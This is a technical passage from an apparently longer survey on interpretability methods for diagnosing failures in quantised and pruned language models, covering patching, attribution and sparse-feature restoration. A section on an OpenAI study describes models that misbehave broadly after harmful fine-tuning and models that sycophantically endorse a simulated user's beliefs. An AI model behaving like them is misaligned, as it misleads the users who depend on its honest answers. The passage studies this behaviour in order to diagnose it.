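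One of their retrieval tests showed the model 16 pairs of random tokens and asked for the partner of one token. Rounding lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 52.4% to 41.6%. The researchers ranked the attention heads by attribution on 500 examples, then restored the outputs of the top 30 on another 500. This recovered 71% of the lost log-probability in Qwen3-4B, which has 1,152 heads. It recovered 74% in Llama-3.2-3B, which has 672 heads, and 59% in Qwen3-1.7B, which has 448.

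Restoring one head at a time recovered almost nothing. Of the 12 highest-ranked heads in each model, none reliably helped in Qwen3-4B, one did in Llama, and two did in Qwen3-1.7B. The researchers also restored individual connections by sending a head's clean output to one later head and leaving the rest of the run damaged, but none of the 378 they tested reliably improved retrieval. Someone who tested only single heads would probably have concluded that attention contributed little to the failure.

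The result depends on the task. In a simpler test, the model had to copy the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token. Between 7 and 11 of the top 12 heads helped individually on this task.

The researchers next tried to use the diagnosis to repair the model by keeping the same 30 heads at 8 bits. This recovered only 21–32% of the accuracy lost on the retrieval test. None of the versions with some heads at 8 bits measurably improved answers to general-knowledge questions or questions about long documents.

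The error decomposition suggests that keeping a head at 8 bits worked less well than patching because it reduces only the error made in that head, which still receives a residual stream damaged by the rest of the model. Patching copies the head's output from the intact run, which removes all of the error in that output. The two experiments also used different scores, which may explain part of the difference.

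This was one of five attempts to repair or explain the damage, each of which failed a criterion for success that the researchers had fixed in advance. Steering the heads improved the intact model about as much as the damaged one. Protecting the directions that most affected the loss also didn't work. In another attempt, the researchers corrected for the way rounding shrinks activation vectors, but between 83% and 137% of the retrieval damage remained.

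The fifth attempt was a theory that predicted retrieval would fail when the noise in a head's attention scores was larger than the right token's lead over its strongest competitor. In one setting, it predicted a failure rate of 1%, but the actual rate was 37%.

### What random noise does to the same heads

The 30 heads might matter because any disturbance to them, not just rounding, harms retrieval. To check this, the researchers replaced the rounding error with random noise of the same overall size. Restoring the top heads then recovered 96% of the gap in Llama-3.2-3B and 55% in Qwen3-1.7B. In Qwen3-4B it recovered nothing, though that estimate is very uncertain. At least in the first two models, the rescue identifies heads that retrieval depends on, but it doesn't show that rounding damaged them in any special way.

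With rotation, noise did 81–121% as much damage as the real rounding error on the copying test. Without rotation, rounding can be much worse than noise. Rounding the residual stream to 3 bits at a single layer left the median model with only 0.1% of its copying accuracy, while noise of the same size left it with 68%. Randomising only the signs of the rounding errors left it with 70%.

This happens because outliers make the rounding steps so wide that most other values round to zero. In the unrotated 4-bit models, rounding set 93–98% of the values entering the MLP's output matrix to zero. Rounding therefore systematically removes part of the signal, unlike random noise, which disturbs it in all directions.

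The comparison gave a different result for stored knowledge. Llama-3.2-3B lost 227 of the 777 questions it had answered correctly when its activations were rotated and quantised to 4 bits. It lost 506 with random noise of the same overall size, even though perplexity was almost the same (8.94 against 8.84). It lost 242 with noise that kept the size of each individual error but randomised its sign. Noise therefore has to match both the total size of the error and how it is spread across the vector's entries to cause a similar loss.

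The choice of score also affects which part seems responsible. With a less thorough rotation of the inputs to Qwen3-4B's MLP output layer, rounding those inputs alone raised perplexity from 6.75 to 9.32, and rounding every input raised it to 10.11. A better rotation removed the increase from rounding the MLP output layer's inputs, but retrieval accuracy was about as low with either rotation. These inputs therefore seem responsible when the score is perplexity, but an experimenter trying to explain the low retrieval accuracy would have to look elsewhere.

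### Intact heads with damaged input

Pruning a model can leave a component's weights intact but make its output wrong. Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, pruned GPT-2 small and tested it on the kind of sentence Zhang and Nanda used, where the model has to name the person who receives something. Earlier research had identified 26 attention heads involved in choosing the right name. The intact model preferred the right name 94.8% of the time. Removing 30% of the MLP neurons, chosen by weight size, reduced this to 17.7%, even though all 26 heads kept their original weights.

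The heads that copy names still worked, but they copied the wrong name. One gave 65% of its attention to the wrong name and 5% to the right one. Together, these heads added 3.58 logits to the right name's lead in the intact model but subtracted 1.10 from it in the pruned model. There was nothing to restore in the heads' weights, because removing the neurons had changed the heads' input.

Removing half of the attention heads caused a different failure because it deleted the name-copying heads themselves. Accuracy fell to 45.7%, close to chance. Restoring those heads' weights might help here but couldn't help in the first case. Pasting in their clean outputs might help in both, so it wouldn't distinguish the two causes. Faumi and Sumanathilaka didn't test this, because their patches came from a prompt with a changed name instead of the intact model.

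Their explanation for the first failure is less convincing than the attention measurements. They say that pruning removed the largest neurons, on which the heads depend, but they describe the method as removing the smallest. Removing 30% of the neurons at random did less harm, leaving accuracy at 35.6%, so it is unclear what was special about the neurons they chose.

In the intact GPT-2 small, the copying heads raised the right name's lead by 3.58, and the suppressing heads, which make that name less likely, lowered it by 2.09. If a failing run loses both contributions and nothing else changes, the gap is 3.58 − 2.09 = 1.49. Restoring only the copying heads gives a recovery fraction of 240%, restoring only the suppressing heads gives −140%, and restoring both gives 100%.

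A restoration that makes the answer worse may therefore have restored a part correctly. Something similar could explain why, in the activation-rounding experiments, restoring the top 30 heads recovered 178% of the gap in a copy of Qwen3-1.7B with 6-bit activations and no rotation. The patched model gave the right answers a higher average log-probability than the intact model did. The researchers didn't identify which parts of the intact model were lowering the score.

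Suppressing heads can also make a patching result easy to misread. These heads normally lower the score, so when one stops working, its patching effect shifts in the opposite direction from that of a head that raises the score. Faumi and Sumanathilaka found this opposite shift in all 12 pruned models and concluded that pruning had disconnected or reversed the heads' role instead of merely weakening it. A simple loss of function could also explain the shift. Reversal can't explain every case, because the shift also appeared in copies where pruning had removed the suppressing heads completely.

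### What a failed rescue shows

If a patch doesn't bring the answer back, that doesn't necessarily mean the damage is spread throughout the model. Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, concluded that it was spread out in two of the three models they tested. They changed 677 school maths problems in ways that shouldn't affect the answer, such as replacing a character's name or writing "$5" as "5 dollars". Depending on the model, 29–45% of the problems went from a right answer to a wrong one.

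For 60 of each model's failures, Han and colleagues ran the reworded problem and patched in the residual stream from the original, one layer at a time, at the tokens that differed. They counted a failure as rescued if patching any layer restored the right answer. This worked for 43 of the 60 failures in Llama-3-8B, 3 in Mistral-7B and none in Qwen2.5-7B. They describe Llama's failures as localised and those of the other two models as distributed or entangled.

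Another of their experiments casts doubt on this interpretation. They set the output of one attention or MLP block to zero, without copying anything from the successful run. In Qwen, zeroing a single MLP block corrected 29 of the 60 failures, and zeroing a single attention block corrected 24. In Mistral, the figures were 21 and 27. Changing one block was therefore often enough to restore the right answer, even though patching had almost never worked.

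Some of these corrections were probably luck. Qwen has 28 layers with two blocks each, so every problem had 56 chances to be corrected. Some of Llama's 43 rescues could also have been luck, since each problem had a chance at every layer. Han and colleagues don't report how often random changes of the same size would have worked.

The complete failure of patching in Qwen is also odd. Both runs used the same weights, so replacing every token that differed at the model's input would turn the reworded problem back into the original and rescue every failure. Patching just after the first layer should come close. But this assumes that the two prompts have the same number of tokens. Changing "$5" to "5 dollars" may add or remove a token, which would shift all the later ones. If the experiment didn't align them, the patch could have failed for reasons that have nothing to do with how the model makes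 mistakes.

Han and colleagues also note that they concentrated on the answer token, though the model may have gone wrong earlier in its reasoning. Failures that were easy to patch were still hard to repair permanently. The best lasting repairs corrected only 12% of the failures in Llama, 7% in Qwen and 5% in Mistral.

Before interpreting a failed patch, the experimenter should restore the whole residual stream at that layer, at every token. If this also fails and the weights are the same in both runs, the code has a bug. In a compressed model, the later layers may instead be too damaged to use a clean signal, as in Zhou and colleagues' 2-bit copies. If the full patch works but the original patch didn't, the experimenter should restore several parts together, because testing them one at a time would have missed the retrieval heads.

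For a part with both changed weights and a noisy input, comparing three restorations narrows down the explanation further.

| Restore its weights | Patch its input | Patch its output | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Fails | Works | The part itself makes the harmful error |
| Fails | Works | Works | The harmful error comes from earlier layers |
| Works | Works | Works | The failure needs both errors |
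| Fails | Fails | Works | Either error is enough to cause the failure |
| Fails | Fails | Fails | The part is irrelevant, other parts also need restoring, or later layers can't use its output |

The result in the last row is the least informative, especially in a badly damaged model. When Faumi and Sumanathilaka increased the share of removed neurons from 30% to 70%, GPT-2's perplexity rose from 75 to 18,934, but the average size of the patching effects fell by more than half. They caution against reading the smaller effects as a sign of less damage, because patching one part becomes less informative when most of the others are broken too.

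## Ranking sparse features: which ones might explain the failure

Sparse features might show what information a failing run lost, which patching a whole activation vector can't do. But the experimenter has to find the right features, and a dictionary has tens of thousands to a few million of them, so the first step is to make a shortlist.

Let $\Delta a_i = a_i^{\text{ref}} - a_i^{\text{fail}}$ be the change that a restoration would make to feature $i$. The simplest method ranks features by activation difference, which is the size of $\Delta a_i$ averaged over the failing inputs. If the failing and successful runs aren't paired, the experimenter can subtract one group's average activation from the other's.

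Direct intervention measures the effect itself. The experimenter restores one feature in the failing run and records how much the score changes:

$$E_i = m(x_{\text{fail}} + \Delta a_i\,v_i) - m(x_{\text{fail}})$$

Attribution estimates this effect from the gradient of the score in the failing run:

$$\hat E_i = (\nabla_x m\cdot v_i)\,\Delta a_i$$

The term in brackets is the rate at which the score rises as feature $i$ gets stronger. This is the same straight-line approximation as the gradient score for weights.

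| Score | Computing needed for one pair of runs |
|---|---|
| Activation difference | Two forward passes |
| Attribution | Two forward passes and one backward pass |
| Direct intervention | Two forward passes, plus one for each feature tested |

Direct intervention takes fewer forward passes than the size of the dictionary suggests, because most features are at zero in both runs, and restoring a feature that has the same activation in both does nothing. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) used a dictionary for Gemma-2-2B with 16,384 features, of which about 41 are active on an average token. At most about 82 features per token would then differ between the runs, so testing each one separately on a 20-token prompt takes around 1,640 forward passes. That is manageable for one failure and one layer, but 100 failures across all 26 layers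 would take more than four million, which makes attribution the only practical way to start.

### An example with three features

Suppose the model answers correctly when $m$ is positive, and the score depends on three features like this:

$$m = 0.01A + 0.8B - \min(C, 2)$$

Increasing feature C's activation lowers the score until the activation reaches 2, then has no further effect. The failing run has a score of −1.2.

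| Feature | Failing run | Reference run | Activation difference | Slope of $m$ | Attribution | Effect of restoring it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 12 | +12 | 0.01 | +0.12 | +0.12 |
| B | 1 | 3 | +2 | 0.8 | +1.6 | +1.6 |
| C | 5 | 0 | −5 | 0 | 0 | +2 |

Feature A has by far the largest activation difference, but restoring it only raises the score to −1.08, and the answer stays wrong. The later layers hardly use it. It might respond to a word that happens to appear in the reference prompt. Restoring feature B raises the score to 0.4 and rescues the answer, even though it has the smallest activation difference.

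Attribution correctly ranks B well above A but misses C, even though restoring C has the largest effect. The slope at C's failing value is zero, so attribution predicts that restoring C will change nothing. This problem is called saturation, and it is likely to arise in a rescue test whenever a feature is far too strong in the failing run.

### Sparse feature circuits

In 2024, Marks and colleagues used attribution to find the features Pythia-70M relies on to choose between singular and plural verbs. They took pairs of prompts such as "The teacher" and "The teachers" and scored each feature at each token by its effect on the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". The features that scored above a threshold, and the important connections between them, make up what they call a sparse feature circuit.

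They reduced the saturation problem with integrated gradients, which average the slope along the path between the two runs, as Hu and colleagues did for weights. Written for a rescue test, the estimate is

$$\hat E_i^{\text{IG}} = \Delta a_i\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\alpha}\left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_i}\right|_{\alpha\,a^{\text{fail}}+(1-\alpha)\,a^{\text{ref}}}$$

where $\alpha$ takes the values 0, 0.1 and so on up to 0.9, so $N = 10$. In the example, C's slope is −1 at four of the ten points and 0 at the other six. The average is −0.4, and multiplying it by the change of −5 gives 2, which is exactly right.

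Integrated gradients are more accurate than plain attribution but take more computation. Plain attribution scores every layer with a single backward pass, while integrated gradients must be computed separately for each layer, because changing the features in one layer changes the features in the next. With 26 layers and ten points per layer, that takes about 260 gradient calculations per input.

Marks and colleagues checked plain attribution and integrated gradients against direct intervention on 30 inputs. Plain attribution was accurate in most of the model but underestimated effects in the first MLP and the early residual stream, where integrated gradients did much better.

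Because they kept the reconstruction error $\varepsilon$ as a separate component, they could score it like a feature. The reason for doing so becomes clear if one splits the estimated effect of patching the whole activation:

$$\nabla_x m\cdot(x_{\text{ref}}-x_{\text{fail}}) = \sum_i \hat E_i + \nabla_x m\cdot(\varepsilon_{\text{ref}}-\varepsilon_{\text{fail}})$$

The last term is the part of the effect that the dictionary can't describe. Without it, the experimenter couldn't tell from the ranking when most of the effect lay outside the ranked features. If this term is much larger than the feature scores, restoring features probably won't bring the answer back. Marks and colleagues noticed that error terms accounted for less of the effect in circuits built with better dictionaries.

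Including the error can make every feature's gradient zero. If the code computes $\varepsilon$ as $x-\hat x$, it treats $\varepsilon$ as depending on the features, so strengthening a feature reduces the error by exactly the same amount and the two changes cancel. Marks and colleagues avoided this by treating $\varepsilon$ as a constant when calculating the feature gradients.

To check their circuits, they set everything outside a circuit to its average value and measured how much of the model's performance was left. Fewer than 100 features and error terms preserved most of it, while it took about 1,500 individual neurons to preserve half. The comparison isn't quite fair, since one error term is a whole vector and can carry much more than one neuron. The circuit they labelled by hand for sentences like "The athlete that the managers like" preserved only 21% of the performance, although its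 86 parts included recognisable detectors for the subject's number and for the start of the clause.

They ran these checks only from layer 2 onwards, because features in the earliest layers mostly respond to particular words, which may not appear in new sentences. For the same reason, early features shortlisted on one half of a failing set may have no effect on the other half.

### A feature that marked most of the failures

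A small study of GPT-2 small shows the risk of relying on activation differences. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) gave the model 300 of the familiar sentences in which it has to name the person who receives an object. The model got 239 right and 61 wrong. They compared the average activations of 24,576 features at layer 8 between the prompts it got right and those it got wrong, using the last three tokens of each prompt.

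Feature 17,491 had the largest difference relative to its spread. Its average activation was 10.28 on the failures and 0.18 on the successes. An automatic labelling system had described it as responding to cryptographic keys. This suggested that the word "keys" might activate a concept from computer security that interferes with choosing the name.

The prompts used eight objects, and the feature barely activated unless the object was "the keys". The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts with keys (93.3%) and on 19 of the other 255 (7.5%). A feature that only detected the word "keys" would therefore separate the failures from the successes just as well.

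To test whether the feature caused the failures, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi removed its contribution at every token of the 45 prompts. The number of right answers fell from three to two. The feature is almost inactive with other objects, so setting it to zero nearly restores the value it would have in a matching prompt about, say, a book. The result is therefore good evidence that the feature doesn't cause the failures on its own. As the researchers point out, several features could still cause them together, or the damage could happen before layer 8.

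Another possibility is that the model was completing a common phrase instead of choosing the wrong person. "The keys to" often continues with "the", as in "the keys to the car", and the scoring counted any first word other than the right name as a failure. Reading the wrong answers and comparing the probabilities of the two names would help settle this.

Two more checks count against the feature. When the researchers generated new sets of prompts with four other random seeds, the keys prompts still failed at least 75% of the time, but a different feature came first in every set. The top ten features were nearly tied in the original ranking, so small changes in the sample could easily reorder them. A classifier using the raw activation vector also predicted failure as well as one using the 100 best features. Each ranked a random failure above a random success about 93% of the time.

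Leaving out the prompts containing the word "keys" reduced the number of statistically significant features from 146 to 5, so most of the apparent evidence about why GPT-2 fails had come from that one word.

### What activation differences can't settle

More data of the same kind might not have helped. Suppose two features always have the same activation, and the answer depends only on the second. Both correlate perfectly with the answer, but changing the first doesn't change the answer. No statistic computed from the recorded activations and answers can distinguish the two features, because their recorded activations are identical.

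Guo and colleagues prove more generally that if an intervention moves the activations in a direction in which the recorded prompts never vary, the recordings are compatible with any effect, positive or negative. They call scores based only on such recordings observational. Their result covers correlations, activation differences and more elaborate statistics. But someone who has the model can get the missing information by computing its gradient.

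In one example from Guo and colleagues, Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. They ranked features with a statistical method designed for correlated variables. Removing the top feature barely changed the probability, although it altered the activations four times as much as removing the 23rd-ranked feature. Removing the 23rd raised the probability to 0.403, so that feature had been suppressing the right answer. Gradients closely predicted both changes in probability. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their overall results, so it shows that a top-ranked feature can affect the answer less than a lower-ranked one, but not how often this happens.

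Their main experiments are more informative, covering four models and up to eleven tasks, including capitals, arithmetic and name completion. They predicted the effect of removing each feature in two ways, one using the gradient and the other using a straight line fitted to the right answer's log-probability against the strength of the feature's direction at the last token. When removal had any effect, the gradient correctly predicted the sign of the effect in 91–97% of cases, depending on the model, and the fitted line did so in 17–35%.

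The scoring explains much of why the line does worse than a coin toss. A prediction of no change counted as wrong, and the line always predicts no change for a feature that is inactive at the last token. In GPT-2 and the two Gemma models, roughly a third of the features were inactive there and acted only through earlier tokens. An experimenter who compares activations only at the position of the answer would miss these features too.

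Guo and colleagues also used each score to choose sets of up to ten features, then removed them on new prompts. The sets chosen by attribution had larger average effects than those chosen by correlation in every combination of model and task, and larger effects than those chosen by activation difference in most combinations. But the comparison ignored whether an effect was good or bad, which matters as much for a rescue test on features as it does for one on weights.

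### OpenAI's comparison of the two scores

The behaviours developers most want to explain are often hard to reduce to one right word. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) ranked features for two such behaviours in models at OpenAI. OpenAI researchers had previously compared a model before and after harmful fine-tuning and tested the features whose activations differed most. That method required two closely related models, and the features that changed most didn't necessarily cause the behaviour.

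The new method needs only the misbehaving model. It samples several completions of the same prompt and pairs a bad one with a good one. For feature $i$ at token $t$ of the prompt, the attribution for one completion is

$$\delta_{i,t} = -(g_t\cdot v_i)\,\big((x_t-\bar x)\cdot v_i\big)$$

where $g_t$ is the gradient of the completion's loss and $\bar x$ is the average activation over a wide range of prompts. The score estimates how much less likely the completion would become if the activation along the feature's direction returned to its average. Dupre la Tour and Mossing averaged it over the prompt's tokens, subtracted the value for the good completion from the value for the bad one, and averaged again over all the pairs. Their dictionaries typically have two million features, so testing each directly would have taken far too long.

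The model processes the prompt before it writes either completion, so the prompt's activations are identical in both cases. The gradients still differ, which lets the score identify features that were already active in the prompt and favoured the bad completion over the good one.

The first case was a model fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information, which then also behaved badly on unrelated subjects. The researchers used 35 pairs of completions and kept the 100 features with the largest difference in attribution. For comparison, they selected the 100 features whose activations differed most between this model and a separate, well-behaved one.

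The researchers tested both lists by steering, which means adding or subtracting a multiple of a feature's direction while the model writes. They subtracted each feature in the misbehaving model to see whether its answers improved, and added it in the well-behaved model to see whether they got worse. GPT-5 graded the answers. As a control, the researchers showed the typical range of effects from random features. The attribution list contained more features that could steer the behaviour in either direction, and its features had a larger effect on average.

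In the second case, a model sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. The researchers repeated the procedure with 148 pairs and got the same result.

The same feature came first in both attribution rankings. Adding it to a well-behaved model increased misaligned answers by 53% in the first case and undesirable endorsement by 40% in the second, more than any other feature on either list. It was most active on heated political writing, and steering with it produced aggressive, inflammatory text, so the researchers named it the "provocative" feature.

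These results support using attribution to shortlist features, but the two lists differed in their data as well as their scores. The attribution list came from pairs of completions by one model, while the activation list came from a comparison of two models. Some of attribution's advantage could come from its better-matched data.

The steering tests are also limited evidence about what caused the original failures. Adding a feature to a healthy model shows that the feature can produce bad behaviour, but perhaps only at a strength that never occurred in the failing completions. Subtracting it from the misbehaving model is closer to a rescue, but the experimenter chooses how much to subtract rather than taking the amount from a successful run. A feature that makes a model provocative could plausibly worsen many kinds of answer, so it may rank first in both cases more because it is powerful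 than because the failures share a cause.

A rescue test would also need a different baseline. Dupre la Tour and Mossing compared each activation with an average over many prompts, which suits failures caused by something present in the prompt. If the failing run lacks a feature that is rare in ordinary text, the feature's activation is close to the average, and its score will be near zero. Using the activation from a successful run as the baseline, as in $\Delta a_i$, would reveal the missing feature.

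### When attribution goes wrong

*AtP* (2024), a study of attribution for larger parts of a model, warns of two failure modes, saturation and cancellation. As an example of cancellation, suppose restoring a part raises the score by 1.0 through one route and lowers it by 0.9 through another, for a total effect of +0.1. If the gradient overestimates the second effect by 20%, the estimated total becomes −0.08, and the part looks harmful even though it helps.

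Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, studied where these errors come from. For a patch that changes an activation by $\delta$, the error is

$$E - \hat E = \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\delta + \text{smaller terms}$$

where $H$ is the curvature again, this time for activations instead of weights. They found that it comes mainly from the layers after the patched part. Correcting only for the curvature of the neuron's own activation function made the estimates worse than leaving them alone.

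In GPT-2 small, direct patching showed that an attention head that detects repeated names had the seventh-largest effect on the name-completion task. Its true effect was 0.765, but attribution estimated 0.174 and ranked it 27th. Adding the curvature term raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The reliability score divides the size of the curvature term by the size of the original estimate, which gives 1.32 for this head. Estimates with a score above 0.3 are treated as suspect.

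The correction can fail when the patch is large. For name completion in Pythia-410M, the correction increased the average error on the five most important heads from 22% to 47%. Splitting the patch into five smaller steps reduced the error to 18%.

For a short list of candidates, patching each part directly seems better than using the correction or the reliability score. Patching takes one forward pass per part and gives the exact effect. The correction and the score both need the curvature term, which takes one forward pass and two backward passes per part.

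The effects of single features are much easier to estimate than those of heads. Zhang and Wang tested about 2,500 features at each of two layers in GPT-2 small, and plain attribution had a correlation of at least 0.9996 with direct intervention. This is probably partly because restoring a feature usually makes a small change. The estimate shrinks in proportion to $\delta$, but the curvature error shrinks with its square, so halving the change halves the relative error. In the same model, attribution's typical error was about 5% for heads and 42% for the whole residual stream.

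The test covered one small model, one task and layers 5 and 9, so it doesn't contradict the underestimates that Marks and colleagues found in early layers. A correlation over thousands of features could also hide a few serious mistakes.

Guo and colleagues also found that attribution estimates were less accurate for larger changes. When they pushed activations along a feature's direction by the feature's highest recorded activation, the estimate was off by more than half for 4–24% of features, depending on the model and how they had chosen the features. At five times that distance, it was off by more than half for 39–74%. A restoration normally stays within the smaller range because it uses a value the feature had in another run, but strong steering may go beyond it.

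Restoring many features at once brings back some of the error, because the combined change is larger and the individual scores leave out interactions between features. When Guo and colleagues removed whole sets of features, interactions accounted for most of the remaining error in Gemma-2-9B but not in the other three models. The sum of the scores on a shortlist therefore only roughly predicts the effect of restoring the whole list.

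## Restoring sparse features: procedure, results and the dictionary's limits

Once the experimenter has a shortlist of features, they can copy each feature's strength from the successful run into the failing one and see whether this restores the right answer. The arithmetic is simple, and most of the difficulty comes from the dictionary, which describes only part of each activation and may describe a damaged model less well than an intact one.

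### The procedure

1. Run the reference and the failing case, and save the residual-stream vector from each at the chosen layer and token.
2. Encode both vectors with the same dictionary.
3. Decode the failing run's code and subtract the result from its vector. The remainder is its reconstruction error, $\varepsilon_{\text{fail}}$.
4. In the failing run's code, replace the strengths of the chosen features with their values from the reference run, and leave the other features alone.
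5. Decode the edited code, add $\varepsilon_{\text{fail}}$, put the vector back into the failing run and let the later layers continue.

If $S$ is the set of chosen features, the new vector is

$$x_{\text{new}} = \sum_{i\in S} a_i^{\text{ref}}v_i + \sum_{i\notin S} a_i^{\text{fail}}v_i + b_{\text{dec}} + \varepsilon_{\text{fail}} = x_{\text{fail}} + \sum_{i\in S}\Delta a_i\,v_i$$

Three extra runs help catch mistakes. Restoring no features should reproduce the failing output exactly. Restoring every feature and the reference run's error term should give the same result as patching the whole vector. Restoring every feature but keeping $\varepsilon_{\text{fail}}$ shows how much of that result the features can reproduce alone. If patching the whole vector rescues the answer but restoring every feature doesn't, the missing information is probably in the error term, and a better shortlist is unlikely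 to help.

### Dropping or swapping the reconstruction error

Suppose the model answers correctly when $m = p + e - 4$ is positive, where $p$ is the strength of a plural-subject feature and $e$ is the contribution of the reconstruction error. The failing run has $p=1$ and $e=2$, and the reference run has $p=3$ and $e=4$.

| Error term in the patched run | $m$ with no feature restored | $m$ with the feature restored |
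|---|---|---|
| From the failing run | −1 | +1 |
| Dropped | −3 | −1 |
| From the reference run | +1 | +3 |

The first row is the correct test, and in it restoring the feature rescues the answer. Dropping the error hides this rescue because the new damage cancels the benefit. Taking the error from the reference run produces a correct answer before the experimenter has restored any feature. If the error had been lowering the score instead of raising it, dropping it could also have produced a false rescue.

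This problem may affect a published result. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, compared features that kept their direction after pruning with features that didn't. They removed one feature at a time and measured how far the model's predictions shifted from the original ones. In Gemma 3 1B, the average shift was 0.695 for the first group and 0.696 for the second. They concluded that a feature's survival doesn't predict its causal importance.

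However, they removed each feature by encoding the activation, setting the feature to zero, and inserting the decoded result. They don't describe adding the reconstruction error back, and their dictionaries for this model left about 37% of the variance unexplained. Most of the 0.695 may therefore come from the missing error, which is the same whichever feature they remove. This would explain why the two groups differ by only 0.1%.

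### Reference values, averages and amplified values

A restoration sets a feature to the strength it had at one token in one successful run. Many studies instead clamp a feature, holding it at a fixed value such as its average over successful cases or a multiple of that average.

Restoring a feature and clamping it to its average can have opposite effects. Suppose a feature responds to the word "overdose" in a 50-token message. Its strength on that word is 10 in the reference run and 4 in the failing run, and it is 0 on every other token. Restoring the feature raises its strength on "overdose" from 4 to 10. Its average over the reference message is only 0.2, so clamping it to the average lowers its strength on "overdose" from 4 to 0.2 and raises it from 0 to 0.2 on every other token. Clamping it to twice the average would still lower its strength on "overdose", to 0.4.

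An amplified value has the same drawback as strong steering, since the feature may never reach that strength in a normal run.

### A clinical study with no corrections

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to correct a model that overlooks medical emergencies. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 400 patient messages, 144 of which doctors had judged to describe a hazard. The model flagged 65 of the hazards and missed 79.

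They trained a dictionary on layer 14 and picked the 20 features most strongly associated with hazards. While the model wrote its replies, they clamped these features to their average strength in the hazards it had flagged. This corrected none of the 79 misses (95% interval 0–4.6%) and broke none of the 65 correct detections. Doubling the strength or clamping 20 random features instead gave the same result.

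They also tried what they call activation patching at layer 22. They took the difference between the average activations for flagged and missed hazards, scaled it to a length of 1, and added it to the model's activation. This corrected 6 of the 79 misses and broke 6 of the 65 detections.

Neither experiment is strictly a rescue test, because the missed messages had no successful run to copy from. A fairer test would pair each missed message with a reworded version that the model flags.

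Basu and colleagues conclude that current methods can't reliably turn what a model represents into better answers. They attribute the 0 of 79 result to later layers compensating for the change, because information can bypass any single layer through the residual stream. But they edited the residual stream itself, the path that information would take.

None of the 432 results changed across three conditions with 144 hazards each, so the edit may never have reached the model. Rebuilding the residual stream through the decoder, as the method section describes, would normally change some replies even without clamping. A simple check is to set the whole vector to zero and confirm that the model's output becomes incoherent, but the study doesn't report doing this.

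The dictionary was also weak. The researchers trained its 16,384 features on 62,662 tokens, fewer than four per feature. An average of 1,455 features were active on each token, compared with about 41 in the same-sized dictionary that Guo and colleagues used for Gemma-2-2B. With so many active at once, 20 features may carry very little of the activation. The study reports no reconstruction score.

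Even a good dictionary might not have been enough. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries on the same layer of Qwen2.5-7B with five million tokens, then patched five features at a time to switch a sentence's verb between singular and plural. Their best version worked in only 4.2% of cases. Choosing between "is" and "are" is much simpler than recognising a medical emergency, so 0 out of 79 would not be surprising even if the edit had worked.

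The choice of layer and features is also open to question. Basu and colleagues chose layer 14 because it is in the middle of the model. They looked for features that separate hazardous messages from benign ones, but the failure to be explained is that the model flags some hazards and misses others. A hazard feature could be equally strong in both groups, so clamping it would change little.

Some of the features may not concern hazards. Doctors invented 132 of the 144 hazardous messages for the study, while 188 of the 256 benign ones came from real patients. A feature that only distinguishes invented messages from real ones would therefore be associated with hazards. This could help explain why 3,695 features, almost a quarter of the dictionary, passed the significance test.

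The same problem affects the evidence that the model recognises the hazards internally. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, and it ranked a random hazardous message above a random benign one 98.2% of the time. A classifier given only whether each message was invented would score about 83%, counting ties as half. The probe clearly beats that, but its score overstates the model's understanding of medicine. A probe also shows only that information is present, and later layers may not use it.

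The original scoring matched phrases such as "call your doctor" and did not count replies that told the care coordinator to contact the patient's doctor. A refined version raised the number of detected hazards from 65 to 105, so at least 40 of the 79 recorded misses already contained suitable advice. An intervention could correct those replies only by changing their wording.

The 6 corrections and 6 breakages probably reflect general instability, because a random vector of the same length, added at layer 23, corrected 7 and broke 7. The researchers also found the original misses by random sampling but used greedy decoding for the steered replies, so some answers may have changed for that reason alone.

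Larger changes did have a specific effect. At five times the strength, the patch at layer 22 corrected 16 misses and broke 5 detections, while a random vector of the same length at layer 23 corrected 3 and broke 9. So the later layers respond to a difference between flagged and missed hazards. But the reported counts leave out benign messages, so the patch may simply have made the model flag messages more often.

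The study also included Steerling-8B, a model that computes the strengths of 33,732 named concepts as part of its normal operation. Setting hazard-related concepts to zero corrected 17 of 85 misses and broke 25 of 47 detections. Doing the same to random concepts corrected 26 and broke 29. Nearly all the concepts had strengths close to zero, and the researchers think they contribute very little to the model's output, even though they have clear names.

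### Information in the error term can reappear as features

An informal experiment on Gemma-2-2B examined why removing the error terms from the residual stream does so much damage. It used phrases like "The girls that the assistants hate", which the model should continue with a plural verb to match "girls".

The experimenters replaced the error terms at the last token with their averages over the dataset, in every layer except the final two. On a scale where 1 is the intact model's performance and 0 is its performance with everything averaged, the score fell to 0.13. They then kept the error terms at their averages and restored features to their values in the intact run.

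Restoring the highest-ranked feature at layer 18, which responds to plural subjects, had no effect. Restoring 25 features in that layer raised the score to about 0.6, and restoring 25 in each of layers 18 and 19 raised it to about 0.8. Restoring three features in each of layers 16 to 21 was enough for a full recovery.

This suggests that the information in the earlier error terms mostly affects the verb through a small group of later features. The error terms still matter, because the intact run needed them to compute the feature values that the experimenters copied. As in the "Nobel Peace" example, restoring a late component also restored what earlier components had contributed to it.

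The experimenters suspect that the model builds some features gradually over several layers. A dictionary for one layer might not capture a partly built feature, leaving it in the error term. They tried to test this with a dictionary that covers several layers, but couldn't train a good one. The error terms might also contain ordinary features that the dictionaries missed.

The result doesn't fully hold in the last layer, where no combination of features made up for removing the error term. The experiment also provides little evidence about borderline failures, because the experimenters kept only the 16,433 of 50,538 sentences on which the intact model strongly preferred the right verb. This was a sensible precaution, since small gaps in preference had distorted the scores.

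A rescue test is worth running at several layers. If restoring features fails at layer 14 but patching the whole vector there succeeds, the dictionary may capture the missing information at layer 18.

### Using an intact model's dictionary on a damaged one

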